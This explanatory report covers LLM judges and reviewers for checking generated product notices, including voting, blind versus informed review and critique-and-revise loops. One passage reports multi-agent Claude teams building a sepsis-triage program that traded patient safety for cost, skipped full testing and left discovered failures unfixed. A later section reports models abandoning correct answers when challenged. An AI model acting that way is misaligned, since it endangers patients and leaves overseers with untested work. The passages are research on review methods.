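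Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, came closer to separating the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more capable one. They gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, and measured how improbable the second model found the words of that answer. They calculated the chance that a wrong answer would look more improbable than a right one, where 50% is no better than guessing. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the average was 73%. The same calculation using the first model's uncertainty about its own answer gave 59%.

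On MMLU, the size of the second model's capability advantage made no clear difference, but on trivia questions without a supporting passage, a stronger reviewer helped. For answers by a small Llama model, the larger Llama 3 8B, from the same family, reached 94%, while Qwen 7B, which comes from another company and was less accurate on these questions, reached 74%. The models in these tests had at most about 8 billion parameters, and the second model never gave an explicit verdict, so the results may not apply to current reviewers.

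The retailer can use its own notices to separate the effects of a new session, a different model and a more capable model. It could give the same labelled notices and instructions to four reviewers: the generator's model in the original session, that model in a new session, a model of similar ability from another company, and a stronger model from the generator's own family. Comparing the first two shows the effect of the new session. Comparing the second with the third shows the effect of using a different model, and comparing the second with the fourth shows the effect of capability, as far as the available models allow these effects to be separated.

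It should also record which bad notices each reviewer passes. If two reviewers each pass 30% of bad notices and err independently, both will pass about 9% of them. If both pass the same 25%, adding the second reviewer catches only 5 more bad notices in every 100.

### When several reviewers vote

If each reviewer makes mistakes, the retailer might run three reviewers and follow the majority. Suppose again that 800 of 1,000 notices are good and that each reviewer passes 95% of good notices and 30% of bad ones. If the reviewers make mistakes independently, the probability that a majority passes a bad notice is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%.

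Now suppose that half of the bad notices have an obvious fault, such as a missing warranty, that every reviewer catches. The other half make a plausible but unsupported claim, such as the dishwasher-safe lid, that each reviewer misses 60% of the time. Each reviewer still passes 30% of bad notices overall. But when each reviewer is more likely to miss a fault than catch it, a majority vote lets it through even more often. The vote passes 64.8% of the notices with unsupported claims, or 32.4% of all bad notices.

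| Rule | Good notices released | Bad notices released | Adherence among released notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 760 | 60 | 92.7% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 794 | 43 | 94.8% |
| Majority of three, shared blind spot | 794 | 65 | 92.5% |
| All three must accept, independent errors | 686 | 5 | 99.2% |
| All three must accept, shared blind spot | 686 | 22 | 96.9% |

When the reviewers share a blind spot, the majority vote costs three times as much as one reviewer and releases more bad notices. It does withhold fewer good notices, because the example assumes that false alarms are independent. Requiring all three reviewers to accept still helps, but it withholds 114 good notices and removes far fewer bad ones than it would if errors were independent. If all three reviewers always missed a particular fault, neither rule would catch it.

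*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives a general condition for when voting backfires. Let *F*₁ and *T*₁ be the false and true accept rates of one call, and *F*ₖ and *T*ₖ those of a majority of *k* calls. For a given task, the majority lowers adherence among accepted outputs if:

*F*ₖ/*F*₁ > *T*ₖ/*T*₁

The vote makes accepted outputs less reliable when it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. In the blind-spot example, wrong acceptances rise by a factor of 1.08 and correct ones by a factor of 1.045.

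The paper used verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama 3.1 70B, with each call going to one of the eight at random. On the mathematics set MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using the majority verdict of nine calls instead of one call raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. The extra calls changed the share of problems for which the pipeline submitted a correct answer by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

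On the science questions in GPQA, taking the majority vote of nine reviews cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised correct acceptances by 7%. This increased the share of questions answered correctly by 3.3 percentage points with 16 candidate answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

These figures leave out the cost of the calls. When each judge call cost as much as generating another answer, always using nine calls scored 1.7 points below the best use of the same budget on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Always using one call scored 0.1 points below it on MATH-500 and 2.6 points below it on GPQA. The retailer can use a small labelled sample to find out which kind of task it has, and a moderate number of calls may work better than always using one or nine.

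Weighted combinations of reviewers can do better than language-model judges on one task and worse on another. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also tested the combined scores from Weaver, which weights 33 weak reviewers. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate gave the correct answer on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for the language-model judges. On GPQA, it gave the correct answer about 43% of the time, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

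A large panel can also do worse than its best member when the models answer questions themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the other models often outvoted it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A retailer that has identified one clearly better reviewer could lose accuracy by giving weaker ones an equal vote.

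### When agents share the work of checking

When reviewers vote, each one at least judges the whole output, whereas agents working in a team may each check only their own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks that included building a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but no program could do both. Each team had a manager and eight agents that wrote separate parts of the program.

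Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview instances caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than programs built by the same model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. Because the cost and safety targets conflicted, part of the gap reflects a choice to save money at the expense of safety rather than an inability to build a better program.

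Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve each agent's part before the agent could finish. They tried dedicated reviewers, agents reviewing each other's work, and review by the manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole program.

To find out why, they had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, so they discovered its failures less often. They were also less likely to try to fix the failures they did discover. These three differences accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. This supports an explanation known in human groups as diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. However, the analysis is correlational, and these behaviours explained the gap less clearly on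 a second task, recommending news articles.

Two changes together worked best. The manager wrote a document stating the safety requirements for the whole program, and one agent was made responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, averaged across models, and brought the teams' results back into the range of single agents' results. Appointing the responsible agent without the document raised the share by about 26 points, but the gain was less consistent across models.

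All the agents were Claude models, and they were building software together, which is much more complicated than reviewing a 100-word notice. Still, a retailer could create a similar gap by giving each of five reviewers one requirement. Each might approve its part while all five miss that a sentence about the warranty contradicts the safety warning. One reviewer should check the finished notice, after any edits, against the full standard and be able to stop its publication.

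## What the reviewer must be shown and asked

A reviewer that has the finished notice and all five requirements still can't judge the claim about the dishwasher-safe lid without the data sheet. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives a real example of the same problem from RAGTruth, a collection of answers by systems that retrieve relevant passages before answering. People have marked the errors in these answers.

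A user asked how much it costs, on average, to add a second floor to a house. The system found three passages but replied that the cost couldn't be determined from them. Kumar and colleagues showed this answer alone to a model judge three times, and each time the judge found nothing wrong. The answer was fluent, and declining to guess looked like sensible caution. When the judge also saw the three passages, it flagged the answer, because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

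### Blind and informed reviewers

An informed reviewer sees the material the output had to respect, and a blind reviewer doesn't. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho compared the two by giving the same model the same prompt with and without that material. Their judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. One test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, which pairs each claim with a document and a human verdict on whether the document supports it.

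They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good outputs that a judge passes and the share of bad outputs that it catches. With *T* for the true accept rate and *F* for the false accept rate, it is:

(*T* + 1 − *F*) / 2

A reviewer that passes every output scores 50%, the same as guessing. Under plain accuracy, it would score 90% on a batch in which 90% of the outputs are good.

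The three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without the documents it scored about 19 points below the lowest-scoring judge that had them. A more capable model may detect more false claims using what it learned in training, but it can't check a claim against a document it hasn't been given.

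The document also cut Gemini's false alarm rate on supported claims from 43% to 15%. Together with its balanced accuracy, these rates imply that Gemini accepted about 42% of unsupported claims without the document and 26% with it. If the retailer's reviewer had the same error rates and the generator's adherence was 80%, filtering with the blind reviewer would raise adherence among released notices to 84% but withhold 43% of the good ones. The informed reviewer would raise adherence to 93% and withhold 15% of the good ones.

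A blind reviewer can invent faults as well as miss them. On RAGTruth, blind judges flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers that contained no errors. Informed judges flagged 25% to 57%, still far too much for a pipeline that rejects an output after any complaint.

The source's benefit on RAGTruth is less clear because it depends on what counts as finding an error. In a test with 562 marked errors, a small language model decided whether each complaint identified an error. Gemini found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it. When Kumar and colleagues instead counted an error as found if Gemini quoted the marked text, the shares were 95% without the source and 92% with it. Gemini quoted so much of each answer when it lacked the source that its quotes covered most of the errors, whether or not it had identified them. LLM-AggreFact avoids this problem because the judge gives a verdict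 on each labelled claim.

Showing the source helped much less in some other tasks, and in some translations it hurt. For summaries of long documents, balanced accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 70.0%. In translations from English, the share of errors the judge found fell by 7 points for German and 11 for Russian when it was shown the original, possibly because it then mainly checked whether the meaning had carried over.

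### How much of the source, and in what form

A long source makes every review call more expensive, so Kumar and colleagues tested how much of it the judge needed. They gave Gemini 166 RAGTruth answers and counted every error it reported in any of three runs. With the whole source, it found 92.7% of the marked errors and raised 3.36 false alarms per error-free answer. With only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 90.8%. It also raised more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer, perhaps because some correct claims relied on sentences outside the extract. The retailer can send a one-page data sheet in full and save extracts for long manuals.

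Asking for citations reduced false alarms and barely affected how many errors the judge found. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the share of errors found fell by only half a percentage point. However, this was a single experiment with just 33 error-free answers, which drew about 95 false complaints instead of 111, so the retailer should confirm the improvement on its own notices.

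Irrelevant material did little harm if the right source was also there. Adding as many as ten unrelated documents reduced the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the right source with one for a different question did much more harm. The judge raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source and 20.9 with the wrong one. If the retailer's program attached the data sheet for another kettle, the reviewer would probably object to many correct statements. The program should therefore check that the sheet is for the right product before calling the reviewer.

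Kumar and colleagues also varied whether the judge received specific requirements that defined what counted as an error. On average, stating them removed 3.6 false alarms per error-free answer but did not help the judge find more errors, so the requirements seem to help it decide which objections matter. Supplying the source raised the share of errors found by 32 percentage points. These findings are tentative because Kumar and colleagues chose to break the results down this way after their planned analysis did not give the result they had predicted.

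The reviewer should be shown only the requirements that apply to the output. On IFEval, a set of instructions whose constraints a program can check, giving the judge a general list of 25 constraint types raised the share of violations it found by 7.7 percentage points but raised its false alarm rate by 19 points.

A small classification model can sometimes replace the informed language model. Kumar and colleagues used one to test whether each statement followed from the source, then combined the results in a graph linking claims to evidence. On 390 RAGTruth answers, this method found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for Gemini, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It failed on summaries that reworded their sources, flagging 96% of the bad ones but also 92% of the correct ones. Product notices also reword data sheets, so the retailer might have the same problem.

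### When a reference answer misleads the reviewer

The retailer may already have a good notice for the same kettle, written by a person. Giving it to the reviewer as an example of a correct answer could make the review worse. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 632 sentences from news summaries, using the original article, a human-written reference summary, both or neither.

| Shown with the summary | Incorrect sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
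|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 56.5% |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 55.2% |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 76.9% |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 61.8% |

Adding the reference removed about three-quarters of the benefit of the article, probably because an article has many acceptable summaries. If the reference omits something, a correct sentence about it looks unsupported, even though the article supports it. The judge may have relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article.

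References did help with questions that had only one correct answer. On question-answering items from HaluEval, a collection of correct and false answers, balanced accuracy was 91.9% with the reference answer, 85.2% with the supporting facts and 64.5% with neither. But many different notices can meet the standard, as with summaries, so the retailer should leave its old notice out of the review request.

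### One requirement at a time

The program could ask the reviewer whether the notice meets the whole standard or ask about each requirement separately. *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that asked separately. The system, DeCRIM (Decompose, Critique and Refine), was built for instructions with several requirements. After the generator writes a response, a model splits the instruction into a list of requirements, and a critic checks the response against each one. If the response fails any of them, the generator revises it using the critic's feedback, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

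Ferraz and colleagues tested the reviewing step on 982 requirements they labelled themselves, and scored each judge by its F1 for finding unmet requirements. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48.5% when it reasoned about all the requirements in one call and 65.5% when it reasoned about each in a separate call. The separate calls cost about twice as much. Without written reasoning, separate calls scored 54.8%. Much of the improvement therefore depended on the reasoning.

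Their abstract reports that the full pipeline improved Mistral 7B by 7.3% on RealInstruct, a set of real user requests, and by 8.0% on IFEval. The October 2024 preprint and the version published that November give the same figures. Both gains are relative. Adherence rose from 76.8% to 82.4% on RealInstruct (5.6 percentage points) and from 60.1% to 64.9% on IFEval (4.8 points).

Those results depended on a human-verified list of requirements and a critic trained for the task. With a list written by Mistral, the trained critic raised adherence by 3.7 points on RealInstruct and 0.7 on IFEval. When Mistral wrote the list and also acted as the critic without that training, adherence fell by 1.6 points on RealInstruct and did not change on IFEval. Splitting the standard into separate requirements didn't make up for a critic that judged them badly.

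The RealInstruct gains may also be inflated. GPT-4-Turbo scored the final responses, and the trained critic had learned from GPT-4-Turbo's judgements, so the critic may have steered responses toward what that judge accepted. The gains were smaller on IFEval, where a program scored the responses. Each figure also comes from the best-scoring round, which a retailer would not know in advance.

More recent work also supports asking separate questions, though not for every kind of output. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged requirements more accurately one at a time than as a whole checklist, and that explicit reasoning helped. But most of its labels came from models that had also judged one requirement at a time, which may have favoured that method.

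Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, used human labels instead. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, contains 2,458 checks, each of whether a research report or a record of a coding agent's work meets a single requirement. The best of 18 model judges reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the reports and 89.4% on the coding records. The human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels.

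They then tested six judges with several requirements in each call. On research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens, scores changed only slightly, and some improved. On coding records, which averaged about 49,000 tokens, every judge scored lower once a call contained four or five requirements, often by more than ten points. The evidence in those records was spread across many actions and repairs. A kettle notice and its data sheet are far shorter, so the retailer can probably put its few questions in one call, as long as the reviewer answers each separately.

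Peng and colleagues found two common mistakes in the strongest judges' answers. Sometimes a judge treated a partly met requirement as fully met, like a reviewer accepting a notice that mentions a warranty but not its length. At other times it added a condition of its own, like a reviewer rejecting a notice because the warranty isn't in the first sentence.

Telling the judge to be strict did not reliably help. On coding records, a prompt that counted the requirement as met only if it was met explicitly and completely raised one model's score by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2. The retailer has to test such wording on labelled notices with the model it intends to use.

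### Asking for reasons and corrections

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that asking a reviewer model for more than a verdict can make it reject correct programs more often. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty program. The shortest prompt asked only whether the program met the requirement. A longer one also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for both an explanation and a corrected program.

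Differences between the prompts may explain why this seems to conflict with the evidence that written reasoning improves review. Jin and Chen asked for the verdict first, and their longest prompt requested an explanation and a correction only if the answer was no. The models could read the whole prompt before answering, so these instructions may have encouraged them to look for something to correct. Ferraz and colleagues asked for the reasoning before the verdict, whatever the verdict was, as did Pan and colleagues.

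No experiment has isolated this difference, and the tasks and models also varied. The safer choice is still to ask the reviewer for evidence first, for passes as well as failures, and to leave any rewriting to a separate call.

### Whether to show the requirements

The reviewers in Song's experiment did about as well without the original request as with it. This is weak evidence that a reviewer doesn't need the requirements, because Song had planted the errors inside the texts, where a reviewer could notice many of them by reading closely and using general knowledge.

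An output that misses a requirement may show no such sign. A notice that runs to 104 words or omits a safety warning looks normal to a reviewer that doesn't know the instruction set a 100-word limit and required the warning. On IFEval, Kumar and colleagues found that Gemini caught 37.5% of violated constraints without the instruction and 77.9% with it. The 37.5% probably includes some lucky guesses about what the instruction required.

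The retailer should therefore show the requirements to any reviewer whose verdict controls publication. It could add a second reviewer that doesn't see the requirements to look for contradictions and odd claims, but a person should see those complaints before anyone acts on them. Kumar and colleagues also found that letting a generator revise its work in response to a blind reviewer could make the work worse.

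### A review request for the kettle notice

The retailer's program first counts the words and searches for the exact safety warning. It could also search for the model number and warranty, but a search wouldn't show whether the model number belongs to the kettle or to a spare filter. The program therefore checks only the first two requirements, and the request below contains one question for the reviewer about each of the other three.

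> Decide whether a product notice meets the requirements below. Use only the material supplied here.
>
> Material supplied: the manufacturer's data sheet, with numbered lines; the notice, with numbered sentences; and the retailer's warranty terms and safety warning. A program has confirmed that the notice has at most 100 words and contains the warning word for word.
>
> 1. Does the notice identify the kettle by its model number, exactly as written on the data sheet?
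> 2. Does the notice state that the kettle has a two-year warranty?
> 3. Does the data sheet support every other factual claim the notice makes about the kettle? List and judge each claim separately. Leave out the warranty and the safety warning, which come from the retailer.
>
> For each question, and for each claim under question 3, first quote the relevant words from the notice and from the material that supports or contradicts them, with line or sentence numbers. If there are no relevant words, write "none". Then answer "met", "not met" or "cannot tell".
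>
> A claim that the data sheet does not support is "not met". Use "cannot tell" only if the material is missing, unreadable or contradictory. Do not add requirements, comment on style or rewrite the notice.

The exception in question 3 is there because the warranty comes from the retailer. A reviewer that looked for the warranty in the manufacturer's data sheet would not find it and might reject a correct sentence.

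For the faulty notice, the reviewer should quote the words "dishwasher-safe lid", write "none" for the data sheet and answer "not met". The program can check that every quotation appears in the text it is supposed to come from. This catches invented quotations, but it doesn't show that a real quotation supports the verdict.

The program should also combine the answers itself, so that the reviewer can't report a failure and then pass the notice overall. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, uses a similar rule. Its judge gives a verdict and supporting evidence for each requirement, and if any requirement fails, the whole assessment fails, even if the judge calls the failure minor. The retailer's program would reject a notice if any answer was "not met". If no answer was "not met" but at least one was "cannot tell", it would send the notice to a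 person.

The option to abstain is for cases that a yes-or-no question would hide, such as a data sheet that gives the kettle's capacity as 1.5 litres on one line and 1.7 on another. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of their collected requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including those that asked for the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date or source. Their judges then had to answer yes or no about the rest, so the results don't show how well models recognise a question they can't answer.

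The retailer should include some contradictory and incomplete data sheets in its labelled sample to find out. It should also count how often the reviewer abstains on ordinary sheets. If a person charges £2 to check a notice, needless abstentions on 100 of 1,000 notices would cost an extra £200.

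## Sending the critique back for revision: what gets fixed and what gets broken

Once the reviewer returns "not met" for the dishwasher-safe lid, the retailer's program can send that result to the generator with a request for a revision. The generator may delete only the claim, or it may rewrite the whole notice, removing the claim but introducing a new error by dropping a word from the safety warning.

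### When revision raises adherence

The fix rate is the share of bad outputs that the loop turns into good ones, and the break rate is the share of good outputs that it turns into bad ones. If *a* is the adherence rate before revision, the loop changes it by:

(1 − *a*) × fix rate − *a* × break rate

Adherence therefore rises only if:

fix rate / break rate > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the number of good outputs for each bad one. It climbs steeply as the generator improves.

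| Adherence before revision | Fix rate must be more than | Break rate that would cancel a 100% fix rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 times the break rate | 33.3% |
| 84% | 5.25 times | 19.0% |
| 90% | 9 times | 11.1% |
| 95% | 19 times | 5.3% |

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derived this condition and gave an example in which accuracy fell even though the fix rate was higher than the break rate. Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems alone, then answered them again after seeing worked solutions by Mistral, another small model. It fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%) and broke 114 of its 419 right ones (27%), so accuracy dropped from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral answered again after seeing Llama's solutions, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

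The condition also helps explain why GPT-4 did worse on GSM8K after one round of self-correction. Huang and colleagues saw its correct answers fall from 191 to 183 out of 200. Reitich points out that GPT-4 had only nine wrong answers to fix. If it fixed none of them, spoiling eight of its 191 right answers, or about 4%, would account for the whole drop.

Better generators need more precise critiques for the same reason. Suppose a reviewer passes 95% of good notices and 30% of bad ones. About 78% of the notices it sends back are bad when the generator's adherence is 80%, but only 42% are when adherence is 95%. If the generator fixes 60% of the bad notices it gets back and breaks 30% of the good ones, revision adds 7.2 points at 80% adherence but only 0.7 points at 95%. If the reviewer passed only 90% of good notices, revision would lower the stronger generator's adherence by about 0.8 points.

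A strong generator's remaining errors may also be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's correction rate stalled at 20%, while GPT-3.5's reached 68% by the third round. This comparison covers too few models to establish a general rule.

Telling a model that its answer is wrong doesn't always help much either. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes a test that told five models only whether their answers to four-option questions were wrong. Accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than when the models judged their own answers, but most models corrected less than a third of their wrong answers, which is fewer than they would have corrected by guessing among the three remaining options.

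### Early evidence from "Are you sure?"

An objection with no evidence behind it can make a model abandon a correct answer. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are You Sure?* with what they called the FlipFlop experiment. They had ten models answer classification questions from seven tasks, then challenged each answer with a phrase such as "Are you sure?". The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average.

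All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But it started at 88% accuracy, with about seven right answers for every wrong one, so its accuracy could rise only if it fixed wrong answers at more than seven times the rate it broke right ones. Its accuracy would have fallen even if every wrong answer it changed had become right. It fell by 6.4 points.

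The wording of the challenge mattered too. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered the models' scores by 7.2 points on average, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered them by 22.9. A reviewer's false alarm resembles the second challenge, because both are claims that something is wrong.

These models are old, and a challenge is not a detailed critique. Kumar and colleagues tested critiques directly in 2026.

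### A repair experiment scored by a program

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B wrote 1,080 responses to IFEval instructions, meeting 84% of the 1,664 constraints in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed each response three times, and the model that wrote it revised it once using the combined complaints. If the reviewer found no fault, the response stayed unchanged. IFEval's own program then checked every constraint again, so the reviewer did not score the revisions.

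Here the blind reviewer saw only the response, and the informed reviewer saw the instruction too. A third reviewer also saw both but could report only which types of constraint had failed. In a revise-only control, the generator still had the instruction but revised without feedback. In another condition, it received perfect feedback from the program.

| Feedback to the generator | Constraints fixed | Constraints broken | Constraints met afterward |
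|---|---|---|---|
| Blind reviewer | 90 | 331 | 70% |
| Revise-only | 98 | 56 | 87% |
| Informed reviewer, types only | about 93 | 78 | 85% |
| Informed reviewer, free text | about 128 | 64 | 88% |
| Perfect list of failures | about 111 | 13 | 90% |

(The approximate figures follow from the number broken and the net change.)

The blind reviewer's critiques led the generator to break six times as many constraints as it broke when revising without a critique, and did not help it fix more. With the critiques, it fixed roughly 34% of the unmet constraints and broke 24% of the satisfied ones. Because 84% of constraints were already satisfied, the fix rate had to be more than 5.25 times the break rate for revision to improve adherence, and it was far below that. Without a critique, the fix rate was about nine times the break rate.

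The informed reviewer's advantage over the revise-only control was only 1.3 points. On a subset of 300 responses, revise-only gained more, 5.9 points compared with 4.8 for the informed reviewer. Kumar and colleagues therefore don't claim that the informed reviewer did better than no reviewer on IFEval. A retailer might get most of the gain without a review call by telling the model to reread the requirements and revise.

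Even with the perfect list, the generator fixed only about 42% of the unmet constraints. The list's advantage came mostly from leaving satisfied constraints alone. A better reviewer could not have raised adherence much further with these generators.

Kumar and colleagues later divided the blind reviewer's 331 breakages into two groups. In 185 cases, the critique had wrongly flagged the constraint that broke. In the other 146, the critique had not flagged that constraint, and the generator broke it while changing something else.

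This split probably overstates the damage from obeying particular complaints. Satisfied constraints that the blind reviewer complained about were only 1.3 times as likely to break as those it didn't mention. At the rate for unmentioned constraints, about 140 of the 185 would have broken anyway, so much of the harm seems to have come from unnecessary rewriting in general. The ratio was 2.8 for the informed reviewer, so its false complaints were more closely tied to what broke.

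### Results on other tasks and with another reviewer

Kumar and colleagues ran the same loop on 300 questions from HaluEval QA and 300 mathematics problems from GSM8K, with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator. They repeated all the reviews with Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows changes in percentage points and uses the 300-response subset for IFEval, so that both reviewers are compared on the same responses.

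| | IFEval | HaluEval QA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence before revision | 85% | 77% | 88% |
| Revise-only | +5.9 | −3.0 | −19.3 |
| Gemini, blind | −12.0 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Gemini, informed | +4.8 | +1.3 | −2.0 |
| Haiku, blind | −9.2 | −7.3 | −3.7 |
| Haiku, informed | +7.1 | +15.7 | +5.7 |
| Perfect feedback | +7.4 | +4.7 | +3.0 |

On GSM8K, the instruction to revise was the most harmful feedback. It cut the share of correct solutions from 88% to 69%, because the generator broke 69 of its 265 correct solutions and fixed only about 11 of the other 35. Both blind reviewers did less damage, presumably because they left some solutions alone.

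On HaluEval QA, the blind reviewer saw the question and the answer but not the supporting facts. When Gemini was the blind reviewer, the result was too close to the revise-only result to show that the complaints themselves did any harm.

Informed reviews by Haiku helped on all three datasets, and did so again in two repeat runs. Those by Gemini gave clear gains only on IFEval. The retailer therefore has to measure the repairs with its chosen reviewer, because showing a reviewer the right material is not enough to ensure a gain. Even Haiku's advantage over revise-only on IFEval was small, and it vanished in one of the repeat runs, which gained only 5.0 points.

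Haiku also beat the perfect feedback on HaluEval QA and GSM8K, where the perfect feedback was only that the answer was wrong. Haiku could explain the error and, on HaluEval QA, pass on facts from the source. In a separate test on HaluEval QA, Llama answered 92.6% of questions correctly when it had all the supporting facts from the start, about the same as after Haiku's reviews. Giving Llama those facts may therefore have produced some of the 15.7-point gain without a reviewer.

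### When a second attempt helps without a critique

Kumar and colleagues suggest that revise-only helped on IFEval because the generator could reread the instruction and find a missed constraint. With a finished arithmetic solution, the generator had nothing new to consult, so the request to revise mainly encouraged it to change a correct answer. The break rates of about 4% on IFEval and 26% on GSM8K fit this explanation. But Qwen3 14B wrote some of the IFEval responses and none of the arithmetic solutions, so the choice of model may account for part of the difference.

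*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much broader test, in which 29 open models revised their answers without outside feedback. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests causal reasoning. More forceful instructions to change an answer increased the number of answers broken more than the number fixed. A neutral instruction did the least harm but still lowered average accuracy on BoolQ.

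Starting accuracy explains most of the difference between two GSM8K results for Llama 3.1 8B. The model lost 19 points in one experiment, where it started at 88%, but gained 25.5 points in Zhang's test, where it started at 17%. The lower starting accuracy may be due to different prompts or limits on answer length. In Zhang's test, the model fixed 35% of its wrong answers and broke 19% of its right ones, compared with 31% and 26% in the other experiment. At a starting accuracy of 88%, even the rates from Zhang's test would have produced a loss of about 13 points.

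Zhang also tested a gate, a small program trained to decide from the first answer whether to request a revision. For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, keeping every first answer gave 80.8% accuracy, always revising gave 72.3%, and the gate gave 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate blocked the revisions, so accuracy did not improve. These results are exploratory, since Zhang could not confirm that every gate's training and test data were separate. They still show why a retailer should compare selective revision with both always revising and never revising.

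### Hidden requirements and repeated rounds

Kumar and colleagues also tested a more common arrangement than hiding the whole instruction from the reviewer. In this one, the reviewer sees the user's request but not the rules that the company gave the generator separately. To simulate this, they removed all requirements about format, length, case, keywords and structure from the IFEval instructions and showed the reviewer what remained. Acting on its complaints fixed 28 constraints and broke 66, a loss of 8.0 points. Two repeat runs lost 8.0 and 8.4 points.

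The retailer would make this mistake by giving the reviewer the request "write a notice for this kettle" without the five requirements. When the reviewer saw only a random 63% of the constraints, the loop still gained 4.2 points, nearly as much as with the full list.

Each further round of blind review lowered the share of constraints met, although the reviewer judged the new text afresh each time. On the 300-response subset, the share fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. Passing on only the blind reviewer's most severe complaint reduced the one-round loss from 10.1 points to 3.8. The informed reviewer's gains shrank to almost nothing by the third round.

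### How well the explanation holds up

Kumar and colleagues attribute the damage to the pressure to revise, which does more harm when correct work is easy to spoil, and to wrong complaints, which do more harm when they make up a larger share of the critique. The GSM8K result supports the first explanation, and the contrast between blind feedback and revise-only on IFEval supports the second.

Several of their predictions failed. They expected a report limited to constraint types to work better than free text and to break fewer constraints, but it did worse on both counts. They also expected a gain from asking the reviewer whether the response met every constraint instead of whether it was good. This change cut the false alarm rate from 55.3% to 40.5% but did not improve the final result, as it should have if the damage from false complaints were proportional to their number.

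The researchers noticed that more precise feedback was associated with better results only after their original prediction for IFEval had failed. The same order then appeared on HaluEval QA and GSM8K, but each test ranked only three kinds of feedback, so chance alone would produce the predicted order one time in six. Perfect feedback also had a built-in advantage. The explanation plausibly describes these experiments, but a retailer can't use it to calculate how much a particular critique would help.

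The models are also small or inexpensive, and well behind the strongest of late 2026. A better generator might follow a critique more carefully and introduce fewer errors when revising. But more of its outputs would be good to begin with, so revision could damage more of them, and the net effect could be positive or negative.

### Critiques that specify the edit

Training a model to explain a fault and propose a specific correction may make revisions more reliable. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained models to score an answer on one criterion, give a reason, suggest an edit and then rewrite the answer. The rewriting improved 73.2% of answers, left 20.1% unchanged and degraded 6.7%. Without this training, Mistral 7B improved 56.7% and degraded 27.4%.

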